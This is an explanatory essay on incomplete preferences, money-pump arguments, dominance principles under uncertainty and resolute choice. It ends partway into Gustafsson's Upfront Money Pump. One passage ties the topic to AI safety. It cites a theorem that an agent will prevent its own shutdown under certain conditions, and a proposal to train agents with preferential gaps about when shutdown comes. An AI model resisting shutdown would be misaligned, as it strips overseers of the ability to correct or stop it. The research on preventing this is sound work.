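# Resolute Choice, Precommitment and Internal Bargaining for Agents with Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty

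## What are incomplete preferences, and how can they leave an agent worse off?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Under the standard account, expected utility theory, each outcome has a number (its utility), and the agent should choose the option with the highest total utility after weighting each outcome's utility by its probability. One of the theory's axioms, completeness, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. Cailloux and Destercke (2018), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, note that work on the preferences of people and artificial agents often assumes completeness. *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences* (2013) argues that people violate the axiom all the time and that decision theory should be revised so that it can advise them.

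An agent with incomplete preferences can make a series of choices that are each acceptable by themselves but together leave it with something it likes less than what it could have had. Some philosophers conclude that a rational agent must not have such preferences. Others think the agent can keep them and protect itself by binding its later choices, through a plan it sticks to, a commitment it makes beforehand, or a contract among the parts of itself that rank options differently.

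### Preferential gaps

Someone choosing between an apple and an orange may find them too different to compare, so that she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this a preferential gap and defines it in terms of liking one thing at least as much as another. If she likes the apple at least as much as the orange but not the reverse, she strictly prefers the apple. If she likes each at least as much as the other, she is indifferent. If she likes neither at least as much as the other, she has a preferential gap. Preferences are incomplete when they contain at least one such gap.

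From the outside, a gap looks a lot like indifference, since in both cases she may take either fruit. The difference shows when one option gets slightly better or worse. Elliott Thornley illustrates this with two cases in his 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems*. In the first, an agent is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. Adding a dollar to either pot makes the agent prefer that pot, and removing one makes it prefer the other. In the second, the agent chooses between a Fabergé egg and its own long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may still leave the agent with no preference between them.

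A is the egg and B is the album. A+ is the egg with a dollar added (a sweetening of A), and A− is the egg with a dollar taken off (a souring of A). The agent prefers A+ to A and A to A−, but it has a gap between B and each of the three. It has no preference between A and B or between B and A−, yet it prefers A to A−, so a lack of preference does not carry over from one pair to the next. The insensitivity has limits, since a large enough sum would presumably settle the choice between egg and album.

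Gustafsson makes this insensitivity part of what he means by a gap. Without this requirement, we could take an agent with complete preferences and relabel all its indifferences as gaps, changing nothing else. The agent would be no easier to exploit than before, and the dispute about completeness would have no practical content. He also assumes, as a substantive claim about rationality, that the insensitivity is symmetrical. If a gap remains when the egg is made slightly worse, it also remains under some slight worsening of the album.

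An agent that always ends up choosing something may still lack a complete ranking, because, as Thornley points out, it may be picking arbitrarily. But an agent does not have a gap in its preferences merely because it has never thought about a pair of options. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two things in a certain way if one compared them, much as a pocket calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. On this view, an agent has a gap only if it would still not rank the two options after comparing them.

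Gaps can also hold between lotteries, that is, sets of outcomes with a probability for each. Gustafsson borrows an example from the game theorist Robert Aumann. Someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea when coffee is very likely, and prefers the lottery when coffee is unlikely. She may have a gap over a range of probabilities in between, rather than an exact probability at which her preference flips.

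### Two utility functions and their completions

A common way to model incomplete preferences is to give the agent a set of utility functions, rather than the single one used for complete preferences. For example, an owner might be torn between thinking like a collector and like a member of the family. Both ways of thinking assign the same value to a dollar but different values to the egg and the album. The numbers below are illustrative.

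| Option | Collector's function | Family function |
|---|---|---|
| A+ (egg plus a dollar) | 11 | 3 |
| A (egg) | 10 | 2 |
| A− (egg less a dollar) | 9 | 1 |
| B (album) | 2 | 10 |

The agent prefers one lottery to another if it has at least as much expected utility on every function and more on some. It is indifferent if the two have equal expected utility on every function. If each lottery has more expected utility than the other on some function, the agent has a gap. The table therefore gives the pattern described above. On both functions, A+ has more utility than A, and A has more than A−. Every version of the egg has more utility than the album on the collector's function, but less on the family function. Sami Petersen uses a model of this kind in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, relying on a theorem by the philosopher Richard Bradley that such sets can represent a broad class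 of rational agents with incomplete preferences. Some authors go further and treat each function as a subagent, a part of the agent with complete preferences of its own.

A completion is a ranking that compares every pair of options and keeps every strict preference the agent already has. In the example, any completion must keep A+ above A and A above A−, which leaves seven places for the album: above A+, between A+ and A, between A and A−, below A−, or level with any one of the three versions of the egg. The agent's own preferences don't favour any of the seven over the others. Petersen cites a result by the economists Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura that a transitive completion exists exactly when the agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it.

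### Two money pumps

The best-known money pump exploits preferences that run in a circle. Gustafsson retells a case from 1955 in which a dean offers a job candidate three contracts. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000 because of the higher salary. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the full professorship to the associate one, both for the prestige. He starts with the full professorship, pays the dean $20 for each of three swaps, and ends up with his original contract and $60 less. A candidate who foresaw all the offers could stop partway, so Gustafsson also constructs a version in which an agent that reasons backwards from the last offer pays at the first one.

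The simplest pump against incomplete preferences is the single-souring pump, which Thornley credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang. The agent starts with A, the egg. At the first choice point it can keep A, which ends the matter, or trade A for B. If it trades, it comes to a second choice point, where it can keep B or trade B for A−. The agent knows all of this in advance. It has a gap between A and B and another between B and A−, so neither trade goes against its preferences. But an agent that makes both trades has paid a dollar for an egg it already owned. On the numbers above, trading the egg for the album loses 8 on the collector's function and gains 8 on the family function. Trading the album for the soured egg then gains 7 on the collector's function and loses 9 on the family function, so the agent ends up 1 lower on both.

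The single-sweetening pump differs only in its last prize. After trading A (the egg) for B (the album), the agent can trade B for A+ (the egg plus a dollar). An agent now goes wrong by keeping the egg because it sees no reason to prefer the album, when it could have had the extra dollar too.

| Plan | Result in single souring | Result in single sweetening |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | A | A |
| Trade A for B, keep B | B | B |
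| Trade A for B, then trade B | A− | A+ |

A plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice point it might reach. A plan is dominated when the agent prefers the lottery of another available plan. Keeping A dominates trading twice in single souring, and the reverse is true in single sweetening.

Because of this reversal, an obvious safeguard fails. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that an agent with incomplete preferences should trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. Such an agent refuses the album in both cases, so it keeps its dollar in single souring but is left with A in single sweetening. Thornley makes this point in a comment on *Why not subagents*, a later essay by Wentworth and David Lorell.

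It matters in both pumps that the agent knows the offers in advance because, as *Money-Pump Arguments* stresses, losing to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality. Thornley compares an agent that keeps A, unaware that A+ was coming, to a person who didn't buy a winning lottery ticket. The offers in both pumps are certain, and the case is more complicated when the agent knows only their probabilities.

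### Forcing and non-forcing pumps

Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. A pump is non-forcing if going along is never irrational but is not required in at least one step. Single souring is non-forcing because an agent that has traded the egg for the album can keep the album, since it does not prefer the soured egg. It could also have kept the egg to begin with. Single sweetening is non-forcing too, since the agent may make both trades without acting against any preference. In both cases, the bad result depends on a choice across a preferential gap, where the agent's preferences do not require either option.

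Single souring is therefore a poor way to make money. Gustafsson concedes that the exploiter may hand over the album, receive the egg, and get nothing further. But an agent that might lose a dollar for nothing still has reason to worry. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences would have let it avoid doing so. Opportunism is a much harder standard to meet, and it is the one that the two basic pumps threaten.

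Gustafsson also thinks he can turn the permission to lose into a compulsion. In single souring, an agent that makes both trades ends with A−. He argues that this series of choices is irrational, so at least one of the choices must be irrational. It cannot be the second trade, because by then the egg without the fee is gone, and its loss is a sunk cost. So it must be the first. And since the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do afterwards, the first trade is irrational even for an agent that would then have kept the album. It follows that, as a precaution, an agent should not give up A for a later choice between B and A− unless it prefers B to A−.

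An agent that follows this rule is safe from single souring, but a longer series catches it. Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump has four choice points. At the first, the agent can take A− and stop, or go on. At the second it can take A−− (the egg less two dollars) and stop, or go on. At the third it can take B and stop, or go on. At the fourth it chooses between A and B−, a soured album. An agent that declines every offer keeps A for free. Now work backwards:

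- At the fourth point the agent has a gap between A and B−, so it might take either.
- At the third, going on could lead to B−, which it disprefers to B, and could not lead to anything it prefers to B. Precaution requires it to take B.
- At the second, the choice is in effect between A−− and B. The agent has a gap there and might take either.
- At the first, going on could lead to A−−, which it disprefers to A−, and could not lead to anything it prefers to A−. Precaution requires it to take A−.

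So the agent pays a dollar at once for an egg it could have kept, and this time the pump is forcing. This result depends on the precaution rule, which Gustafsson grants can seem puzzling when an agent is certain that it would keep the album. The derivation also assumes that only what the agent can still reach matters to its choice, so a plan it made earlier has no role. Defenders of planning deny this assumption.

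### Ways of choosing, and two responses

An agent chooses myopically if it judges each choice without considering later ones. It chooses in a sophisticated way if it predicts its later choices and works backwards from them. It chooses resolutely if it picks a plan at the start and carries it out because it chose that plan.

In single souring, a myopic agent may make both trades. Sophistication is of limited help, because the agent has a preferential gap at the second choice point and so cannot predict from its preferences alone what it will do there. The precaution rule is one attempt to fix this. A resolute agent decides at the outset to keep the egg, or to trade once and then stop, and either plan saves it from paying for nothing. *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences* suggests in a footnote that resoluteness might keep such agents out of money pumps, but Gustafsson rejects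 resolute choice as an answer to them.

The agent can respond in two broad ways. It can complete its preferences by deciding where the album belongs in its ranking. It will then never trade from A to B and on to A−, since that would mean liking B at least as much as A and A− at least as much as B while still preferring A to A−. In single sweetening, the agent also needs foresight, because one that ranks the album below the egg and chooses myopically will still refuse the album and miss A+. Completing its preferences also requires the agent to rank things it had found no way to rank. Alternatively, it can keep the gaps in its preferences and bind its later choices, either by resolve or by precommitment, an earlier act that removes or fixes those choices so that keeping to the plan needs no resolve. The harder part of the dispute is whether an agent that binds itself in this way really keeps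 its gaps or ends up behaving as though it had completed its preferences.

The dispute entered AI safety through the problem of building capable agents that do not resist being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a theorem of Thornley's that an agent will prevent its own shutdown if it thinks it can do more good by staying on and its preferences and way of choosing meet certain conditions. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley proposes training agents to lack a preference between any two courses of events in which shutdown comes after different lengths of time. The proposal depends on these preferential gaps lasting. If a capable agent could avoid dominated plans only by completing its preferences, there would be little reason to expect the gaps to last.

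## What changes when outcomes depend on chance?

In the basic money pumps, every plan leads to one known result, so the agent can tell that it went wrong by comparing its result with what another plan would have brought. When outcomes depend on chance, the same plan can end in different ways, so each plan yields a lottery over outcomes. A good plan can then end badly through bad luck, so the final outcome no longer shows whether the agent chose well. To say that a plan leaves the agent worse off, we have to compare its lottery with the lotteries of other plans.

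In the comments on *Why not subagents*, Thornley keeps the usual definition of a dominated plan, which depends on the agent's preferences between lotteries. This definition is of little use until we know when an agent with preferential gaps prefers one lottery to another. One answer is to compare the lotteries' expected utility on each of the agent's utility functions. Philosophers disagree about whether rational preferences between lotteries must work this way, and the answer affects which plans count as dominated.

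### A loss in expectation that is not a sure loss

Suppose an agent has two utility functions, and write each payoff as a pair, so that (4, 0) is worth 4 on the first function and 0 on the second. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 1). If it lands tails, the agent chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 4). In both cases, one option is better on the first function and the other on the second, so the agent faces a preferential gap. Since it has two options after each result, it has four plans.

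| Plan | On heads | On tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (2, 2) |
| Low | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Favour the first function | (4, 0) | (1, 0) | (2.5, 0) |
| Favour the second function | (0, 1) | (0, 4) | (0, 2.5) |

High scores 1.5 higher than Low on both functions. An agent that picks arbitrarily whenever it faces a gap might still follow Low without making any single choice that goes against its preferences. The other two plans are not dominated, since each scores higher than High on one function.

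Both functions give Low a lower expected utility than High. But if the coin lands heads, the agent gets (0, 1) instead of (4, 0), and if it lands tails, the agent gets (1, 0) instead of (0, 4). It has no preference between the outcomes in either pair. So, unlike an agent that trades twice in single souring, this one never ends up with an outcome it likes less than the one High would have given it.

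The loss becomes almost certain if the agent faces the same situation many times and the payoffs add up. Over 100 tosses, Low yields about 50 on each function and High about 200. High is better by the agent's own preferences as long as the coin lands heads between 20 and 80 times, which is practically guaranteed. A single toss offers no such guarantee, so the case against Low has to rest on a principle about lotteries.

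### A trade that may never come

Wentworth and Lorell's essay led to a dispute about a different case. Wentworth objected that Thornley's planning rule for agents with incomplete preferences works only if the agent knows in advance which trades it will be able to make. Thornley replied with a decision tree in which the agent knows only the probability that a trade will be available.

The agent starts with A (the egg) and can trade it for B (the album). If it trades, it has a 50% chance of being offered A+ (the egg plus a dollar) for the album. If no offer comes, it keeps the album. Let p be the probability that the agent would accept the offer if it came. Trading at the first step is therefore a lottery with a 0.5p chance of A+ and a 1 − 0.5p chance of B.

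Thornley points out that the agent's preferences over A, B and A+ don't determine how it ranks A against this lottery. If it prefers one, it should choose that one. If it has a preferential gap between them, he says, neither choice is dominated. He thinks the same method works for trees of any size. The agent predicts what it would do at each later choice point and uses those predictions to work out what lottery each earlier option amounts to.

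A commenter disagreed. Compare keeping A with a plan to trade and then take A+ whenever it is on offer:

| Plan | The offer of A+ comes | The offer does not come |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | A | A |
| Trade, then take A+ if possible | A+ | B |

The second plan brings something the agent prefers if the offer comes, and something it does not disprefer otherwise, so the commenter concluded that keeping A is dominated. He also thought that Thornley's definition relied on arbitrary preferences between lotteries. He argued that if an agent could rank lotteries however it liked, its preferences over final outcomes would not constrain what it did along the way. Thornley answered that the agent's ranking of lotteries is not arbitrary in this way, because it depends only on the possible final outcomes and their probabilities.

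Thornley distinguished two relations between lotteries to locate the disagreement. A state here is one complete way the chance events could turn out.

- **Statewise dominance:** in every state, lottery X gives an outcome that the agent likes at least as much as the outcome of lottery Y, and in some state it gives one that the agent prefers.
- **Statewise pseudodominance:** in every state, X gives an outcome that the agent likes at least as much as Y's *or has a preferential gap with*, and in some state it gives one that the agent prefers.

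Keeping A is not statewise dominated, because the agent does not like B at least as much as A. It is statewise pseudodominated, because a gap between B and A is enough for that. Thornley accepts that a capable agent will avoid statewise dominated lotteries. Choosing one means passing up something at least as good in every respect the agent cares about, whatever happens. But he denies that the agent must avoid pseudodominated lotteries. If the offer of A+ doesn't come, the agent that kept the egg has something better in one respect than the album, and the test for pseudodominance leaves out this advantage, however large it is.

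### Love and money

Thornley's main example is a choice of career. Someone cares about love and money but has no exact exchange rate between them. One of her two utility functions gives love a weight of 0.4 and money 0.6, and the other reverses these weights. A is a career as an accountant, A+ is the same career with slightly better pay, and B is a career as a musician.

| Option | Love | Money | Score with more weight on money | Score with more weight on love |
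|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| A+ | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 10% chance of A+, 90% chance of B | 9 | 1.1 | 4.26 | 5.84 |
| 50% chance of A+, 50% chance of B | 5 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.2 |

She prefers A+ to A but has a gap between B and each of them. Thornley supposes that she would take A+ only 20% of the time if offered it. Giving up A then leaves her with a 10% chance of A+ and a 90% chance of B. This lottery has expected scores of 9 for love and 1.1 for money. (Thornley's comment prints 0.11, but the error doesn't change the conclusion.) The lottery scores below A on one function and above it on the other, so she has a gap between the two and can keep A without choosing a dominated plan in Thornley's sense.

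The last row shows that she would still have a gap between A and the lottery even if she were certain to take A+ whenever she could. On these numbers, she prefers to give up A only once the overall chance of A+ reaches 10 in 13, or about 77%. When the chance is 100%, the case is single sweetening, where keeping A is clearly a mistake. Pseudodominance has no such threshold, so it would require her to give up a safe accountancy career for a one-in-a-million chance of a slightly better one, with a career as a musician otherwise.

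The commenter remained unconvinced by small gaps of this kind. He agreed that any agent with limited precision will have some, but thought that a more precise version of himself would do better by his own standards, even if the gain was often too small to be worth the effort. Thornley replied that this fits agents that have not yet worked out the right completion of their preferences. Other agents may have no right completion to find, and the commenter's argument does not apply to them.

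### Why pseudodominance goes in a circle

Thornley's other objection is that an agent that always preferred the pseudodominating lottery could have cyclic preferences. Let B+ and B− be slightly better and worse versions of the album, and suppose the agent has a gap between any version of the egg and any version of the album. Consider four lotteries over the same two states, both of which have some chance of occurring.

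| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | Why it pseudodominates the next lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B is preferred to B− in state 1; gap in state 2 |
| 2 | B− | A+ | A+ is preferred to A in state 2; gap in state 1 |
| 3 | A | A | A is preferred to A− in state 1; gap in state 2 |
| 4 | A− | B+ | B+ is preferred to B in state 2; gap in state 1 |

After the fourth lottery, the sequence returns to the first, so the agent would prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 1. The commenter suspected that this cycle appeared only because Thornley was changing the states between comparisons, but the states stay the same throughout the table.

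Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, find a similar circle with just A, A+ and B. Across three equally likely states, three gambles pay (A+, B, A), (A, A+, B) and (B, A, A+). Each gamble pseudodominates the next, and the third pseudodominates the first. Yet all three give a one-in-three chance of each prize, so an agent that cared only about prizes and probabilities would be indifferent between them.

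These cycles are a strong reason to reject pseudodominance. A principle that would make an agent's preferences cyclic is a poor basis for criticising the agent for having incomplete ones. Thornley's tree therefore doesn't prove that such an agent must choose badly under uncertainty. But pseudodominance also doesn't rule out the plan Low in the coin example, because the agent doesn't prefer High's outcome to Low's in any state. To explain what is wrong with Low, we need to compare outcomes across states.

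### Does it matter which state brings which prize?

The coin example has the structure of opaque sweetening, a puzzle the philosopher Caspar Hare introduced in 2010. Low offers an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1). High offers an even chance of improved versions of these prizes, (4, 0) or (0, 4), but with heads and tails swapped. However the coin lands, High gives the improved version of one prize while Low gives the plain version of the other, and the agent has a gap between them.

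Francis and Gustafsson set out two principles that conflict in such cases. According to Stochastic Dominance, an agent must prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, the first is at least as likely to bring something at least as good, and for some outcome it is more likely to. High meets this condition when compared with Low. Both have a one-half chance of bringing something at least as good as (1, 0), and the same goes for (0, 1). High also has a one-half chance of bringing something at least as good as (4, 0), while Low has none. The philosopher Ralf Bader had already argued for comparing gambles in this way when some outcomes are not comparable, in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017).

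According to the rival principle, Statewise Maximality, an agent need not prefer a gamble if there is no state in which it would prefer that gamble's outcome. An agent that follows this principle can lack a preference between High and Low, and it makes no mistake by following Low.

One argument for Statewise Maximality is that the agent knows in advance what it would think if it had all the facts. Whichever way the coin lands, it will not prefer High's outcome to Low's, so it seems odd to insist that it prefer High now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that we cannot always defer to our better-informed selves in this way. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. You know you will not be indifferent between their outcomes once you have seen the coin, but you should still be indifferent between the gambles beforehand.

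They also give a direct argument, which the payoffs of the coin example can illustrate. It assumes, first, that the agent's preferences are transitive. The second assumption is the Sure-Thing Principle, under which an agent comparing two gambles can ignore any states in which they give the same outcome. The third is that if one prize is at least as good as another in every dimension the agent cares about, it does not matter to the agent which side of a fair coin brings which prize. The illustration uses four gambles over three equally likely states.

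| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| G2 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| G3 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| G4 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

To get from each row to the next, we only swap (0, 0) with a prize that is at least as good in both dimensions. The agent is therefore indifferent between neighbouring rows and, by transitivity, between G1 and G4. These two gambles give the same prize in state 3. Ignoring that state leaves an even gamble between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the same gamble with the prizes swapped. So the agent must be indifferent about which state brings which of these prizes, even though it has a gap between them.

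The agent is therefore indifferent between Low and a version of Low that pays (1, 0) on heads and (0, 1) on tails. High is better than that version on both heads and tails, so the agent must prefer High to Low.

The argument casts doubt on the assumption that an agent may judge a gamble by checking for preferences one state at a time. Anyone who resists it has to reject transitivity, the Sure-Thing Principle or the claim about comparable prizes. Rejecting the claim about comparable prizes would undermine reasoning from probabilities even where there are no preferential gaps. The Sure-Thing Principle is more open to dispute. Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that it conflicts with the Allais preferences, a pattern of choices between gambles that some philosophers and economists defend as rational.

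Stochastic Dominance needs a small change when some outcomes are not comparable. Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, describes someone who wants good coffee and a calm place to write. One café gives her both with a probability of two thirds and is otherwise shut, so she gets neither. The other gives her both, only the coffee or only the calm, each with a probability of one third. For each outcome, the first café is at least as likely as the second to give her something at least as good. But getting neither may be so bad that the second café is the better choice. Russell therefore compares the chances of getting an outcome from each set that includes everything at least as good as any of its members. One such set contains every outcome except getting neither. The second café is certain to give her an outcome in that set and the first has only a two-thirds chance, so the first does not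 dominate the second. High still dominates Low under this stricter definition.

The coin example and Thornley's tree come apart under the different definitions of dominance:

| Definition | Does High dominate Low? | Does trading (and taking A+ if offered) dominate keeping A? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility on every function | Yes | Depends on the utilities and the chance of the offer |
| Statewise dominance | No | No |
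| Statewise pseudodominance | No | Yes |
| Stochastic dominance | Yes | No |

### Preferring a gamble to what you have, but none of its prizes

Stochastic Dominance is weaker than the rule that an agent should follow expected utility on every utility function. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2024) describes a case on which the two rules differ. Mira likes both marbles and matchsticks, and the tenth of either is worth as much to her as the fourth. She is risk-neutral. She has a preferential gap between what she owns and each of two trades, one giving her four matchsticks for two marbles and the other giving her four marbles for two matchsticks.

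Lederman asks whether she should accept a coin toss that decides which of these trades she makes. On average, she would gain one matchstick and one marble, which she would happily accept as a gift. But she prefers neither possible result to what she has. Under a principle Lederman calls Negative Dominance, an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second, so she should not prefer the gamble.

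We can turn this into a choice between plans by supposing that Mira can decide after the toss whether to make the trade that comes up. If we write her gains as (matchsticks, marbles), the plan to decline both trades yields (0, 0), and the plan to accept both yields (1, 1) in expectation. Declining both is therefore dominated if we compare plans by expected utility and her utility functions count matchsticks and marbles. Under Negative Dominance, however, she need not prefer to accept both, so declining both is not dominated. Stochastic Dominance does not settle the matter, because neither trade leaves her with something at least as good as what she started with.

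Negative Dominance may sound like common sense, but it conflicts with another plausible principle. Independence says that if an agent likes one lottery at least as much as another, this does not change when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery, and the reverse holds too. Lederman's proof of the conflict also assumes that when the prizes of a gamble differ only in matchsticks, or only in marbles, Mira is indifferent between the gamble and its average. It goes as follows:

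1. Mira is indifferent between what she has and an even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks. The same is true of marbles.
2. By Independence, she is indifferent between what she has and the roll of a four-sided die that pays (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) or (0, −4).
3. Now improve the die by changing (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). She prefers the improved die to what she has.
4. Two of the improved die's prizes, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), differ only in matchsticks, and an even chance of either is worth (−2, 4) to her. The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in marbles, and an even chance of either is worth (4, −2).
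5. By Independence, she is indifferent between the improved die and an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2). This is the original coin toss, so she must prefer it to what she has.

Independence is therefore the assumption that Negative Dominance puts in doubt. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, uses it as one of the axioms to derive a representation of incomplete preferences by sets of expected utilities. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, notes that all such representations imply Independence. Anyone who models an agent with a set of utility functions is thus committed to the conclusion that Mira should accept the coin toss.

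Lederman is undecided. If we keep Independence, Mira has to prefer the gamble for some reason other than preferring one of its prizes to what she has, and he would like to know what that reason is. If we give it up, we need to explain why it fails even for someone who is neutral about risk.

Francis and Gustafsson offer a reason to prefer such gambles. Suppose you can take a job with $160,000 a year and 35 days of vacation, or toss a coin between a job with $100,000 and 55 days and one with $200,000 and 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days. If you value money and vacation linearly, you would presumably prefer the fixed package to the toss, even if you would not prefer it to either possible result of the toss. They conclude that Negative Dominance puts too much weight on how whole outcomes rank and too little on the features that make them worth having.

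Lederman anticipates something like this reply. He grants that it can make sense to prefer a lottery because it gives each *person* better prospects, but he finds the idea less appealing when the prospects belong to abstract dimensions of value. If the utility functions represent subagents with interests of their own, there is a stronger case that a lottery is better when it improves every subagent's prospects. Lederman's doubt is more persuasive if the functions only describe one agent's mixed feelings about marbles and matchsticks.

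*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) uses Negative Dominance to argue against incompleteness itself. It combines Negative Dominance with the principle that a lottery is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. With modest further assumptions, the two principles rule out many forms of incompleteness in what is good for people or good overall. But Lederman does not think that Mira's case is strong evidence for completeness. In his view, the ranking of outcomes could be incomplete but orderly, while the ranking of gambles is a separate matter and may be messier.

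The coin example does not depend on how this dispute ends. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance is consistent with Stochastic Dominance, and builds a theory that includes both but gives up Independence. An agent that follows this theory may decline both of Mira's trades but must still prefer High to Low.

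## Can an agent protect itself by making a plan and keeping to it?

In the coin example, an agent that prefers High to Low never chooses between them directly. It acts only after the coin has landed, when its preferences allow it to follow Low. The obvious remedy is to choose High before the toss and stick to it afterwards.

People need the same remedy when no chance is involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates this with John Broome's example of Abraham, whom God tells to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Suppose Abraham cannot weigh obeying God against saving Isaac. He may reasonably set out, and he may just as reasonably turn back at the foot of the mountain. But turning back is worse than staying at home would have been, because he has badly damaged Isaac's trust in him. This is single souring, with staying at home as A, the sacrifice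 as B and turning back as A−. Abraham could have avoided the loss by deciding at home and keeping to his decision.

### McClennen and Gauthier on resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed resolute choice in the 1980s and set it out in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. He meant it for agents who depart from expected utility theory, whose later preferences can conflict with the plan that looked best at the start. The difficulty is explaining why such an agent should carry out the plan once it would rather do something else.

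McClennen treats the agent as a series of selves. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, he sees the earlier self as partly in control and the later self as not wholly independent of it. The earlier self deliberates and arrives at a rule that shapes the agent's later preferences. The later self has an incentive to keep to the rule when resoluteness is the best arrangement for the selves taken together. *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter of the same book, explains that the agent must be able to defend the plan both when making it and when acting on it.

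David Gauthier, another defender of resolute choice, goes further. *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (Mintoff, 2022) quotes him as holding that his life may go better if he can commit himself to an action, even though, when he performs it, he expects that an alternative would serve him better from then on. Gauthier thinks it is rational to make such a commitment and to limit later deliberation accordingly. Gustafsson therefore reads him as holding that a resolute agent follows its plan even when it prefers not to, whereas he reads McClennen as holding that the agent revises its preferences to fit the plan.

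Gauthier and McClennen both apply their views to the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You will have the money, or not, hours before you are due to drink. When the afternoon comes, you will have no reason to drink, and because you can foresee this, it is hard to form the intention. Gauthier and McClennen reply that rationality means following the way of deliberating that serves you best overall. Someone who keeps plans that were worth adopting gets the million dollars, so they think it is rational to drink.

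Many philosophers find this conclusion hard to accept. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that Gauthier has not shown that a rational intention makes the intended act rational. Derek Parfit, in an essay discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Practical Rationality and Preference*, argues more generally that acting on a disposition can be irrational even if acquiring it was rational. In one of Parfit's cases, a homeowner facing an armed robber takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. His good reason for taking the drug doesn't make his raving afterwards rational.

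This argument mostly doesn't apply to an agent with preferential gaps. If the agent models its preferences with a set of utility functions and starts with a good plan, it can carry out that plan without acting against its preferences.

### Why a good plan only breaks ties

Suppose an agent adopts a plan p that no other available plan dominates. Let n be a choice point that the agent reaches with probability q > 0 if it follows p. The continuation c is the part of p from n onward.

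Now suppose the agent could switch at n to another continuation, c′, that dominates c, scoring at least as high on every utility function and higher on some. Let p′ be the plan that is the same as p except that it switches to c′ at n. Writing U for expected utility on any one of the functions, we have

U(p′) = U(p) + q × [U(c′) − U(c)].

The part in brackets is never negative, and it is positive on at least one function. Since q is positive, p′ scores at least as high as p on every function and higher on at least one. So p′ dominates p, which contradicts the assumption that no available plan dominates p. The continuation of an undominated plan is therefore undominated at every choice point the agent has some chance of reaching.

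At n, the agent may be indifferent between continuing and doing something else, or have a preferential gap between the two, but it never prefers to leave the plan. The plan decides what the agent does only when the agent has no preference between the options. In the coin example, an agent following High takes (4, 0) on heads. Switching to (0, 1) would change the plan's expected utility by half of (−4, +1), from (2, 2) to (0, 2.5). That is worse on the first utility function and better on the second, so the agent does not prefer to switch.

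The proof makes three assumptions.

- **The agent follows expected utility on each function.** This is why an improvement at one choice point adds to the value of the whole plan without changing what the other branches are worth.
- **The probabilities are shared.** The agent uses the same probabilities for every function. At n it still uses the ones it started with, updated only on what it has learned by getting there. (Each function could have its own probabilities, as long as they all gave n some chance and the agent updated them in this way.)
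- **The chances do not depend on the plan.** Swapping in a better continuation must not change the probability of reaching n or what happens on other branches.

The toxin puzzle violates the last of these. If you replace "drink" with "don't drink" in your plan, the billionaire doesn't pay, so you lose more than you gain. So the best plan can contain a step that you would strictly prefer to skip. The same could happen to an agent with preferential gaps if other people can predict its plans and adjust their offers.

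The result also doesn't cover choice points that the agent has no chance of reaching if it follows its plan. An undominated plan can include a foolish choice at such a point, because that choice doesn't affect the plan's expected utility. An agent that got there by mistake would have to make a new plan.

The reverse of the result does not hold either, because Low is dominated although each of its steps is undominated when the agent takes it. An agent that only checks each choice as it comes can therefore end up with Low, so it gains something by having a plan.

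### When resolve has to overrule a preference

The job candidate with circular preferences (full over associate, associate over assistant, assistant over full) finds it much harder to be resolute. In Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump, he holds the full professorship and knows that the dean will make up to three offers. He can pay a small fee now to keep his contract and receive no further offers. If he declines, he can take the associate professorship. If he declines that too, he can take the assistant professorship or keep the full one for free.

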